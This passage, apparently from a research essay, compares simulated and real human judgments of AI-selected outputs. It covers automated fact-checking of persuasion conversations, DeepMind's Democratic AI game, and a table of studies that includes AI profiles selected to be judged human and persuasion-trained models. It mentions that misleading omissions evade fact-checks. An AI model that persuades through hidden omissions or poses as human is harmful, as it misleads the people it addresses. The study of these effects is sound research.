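An accuracy test needs fewer participants. Hackenburg and colleagues had language models extract 466,769 claims from the conversations and check them with a web search. On a sample, the models' accuracy ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers. Such a test finds false statements but not misleading omissions. The earlier draft that hides its costs might contain no false sentences, and only informed judges would reveal the problem.

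People can also learn what a proposal does by living under it. *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), from DeepMind, describes an economic game in which players could contribute money to a shared fund. The researchers used reinforcement learning with simulated players to design a rule for dividing the proceeds, then had real people play for money under that rule and a rival one. The AI's rule reduced initial wealth inequality and penalized players who contributed little. A majority of the players' votes favored it over rules designed by people and over several standard ones.

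The players had experienced the consequences of both rules when they voted, so an attractive description could not have won their support. But a majority vote doesn't show the size of any gap between simulated and real support. A rule that wins 55% of real votes has a majority whether the simulated players gave it 55% or 85%. The simulation also had to predict how much people would contribute under each rule, so a study of the gap should compare predicted and real contributions as well as votes.

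### The evaluations compared

The table lists what people judged in each evaluation and whether the published figures allow a comparison with the simulation.

| System | Arms that people judged | Human sample | Real result | Simulated result and gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| De and colleagues, main test | Supernotes and the best existing notes | 42 people, 100 posts | 75.2% preferred Supernotes, with an average score of 0.32 | All scores above 0.4, so a shortfall of at least 0.08 that includes a change of panel |
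| De and colleagues, follow-up | Supernotes and random drafts | 20 people, 40 posts | 61.5% preferred Supernotes | No predicted win rate, so the gap is unknown |
| Miller and colleagues, Community Writer | Selected notes, with no unselected drafts | Volunteer raters on X over 28 days | 7.9% to 10.5% of posts with a submitted note got a helpful one | No predicted rate, so the gap is unknown |
| Jakesch and colleagues, profiles | Selected, unselected and human-written profiles | 600 people in three tests | Selection raised the rate judged human by 14 points | Predicted gain of roughly 14 points if the classifiers were calibrated |
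| Hackenburg and colleagues, persuasion | Conversations with and without selected replies | About 47,000 people in two experiments, including other conditions | Gain of 2.32 points for open models, and −0.08 and 0.80 for refined ones | No predicted gain in the main results, so the gap is unknown |
| *Moloch's Bargain*, sales | Pitches from the trained and original models | 38 people, 49 products | 56.2% preferred the trained model | 55.9%, so a gap of −0.3 points, give or take about 6 |
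| *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* | The AI's rule, human-designed rules and standard rules | Players in a game with real money | A majority preferred the AI's rule | A majority win alone does not give a gap |
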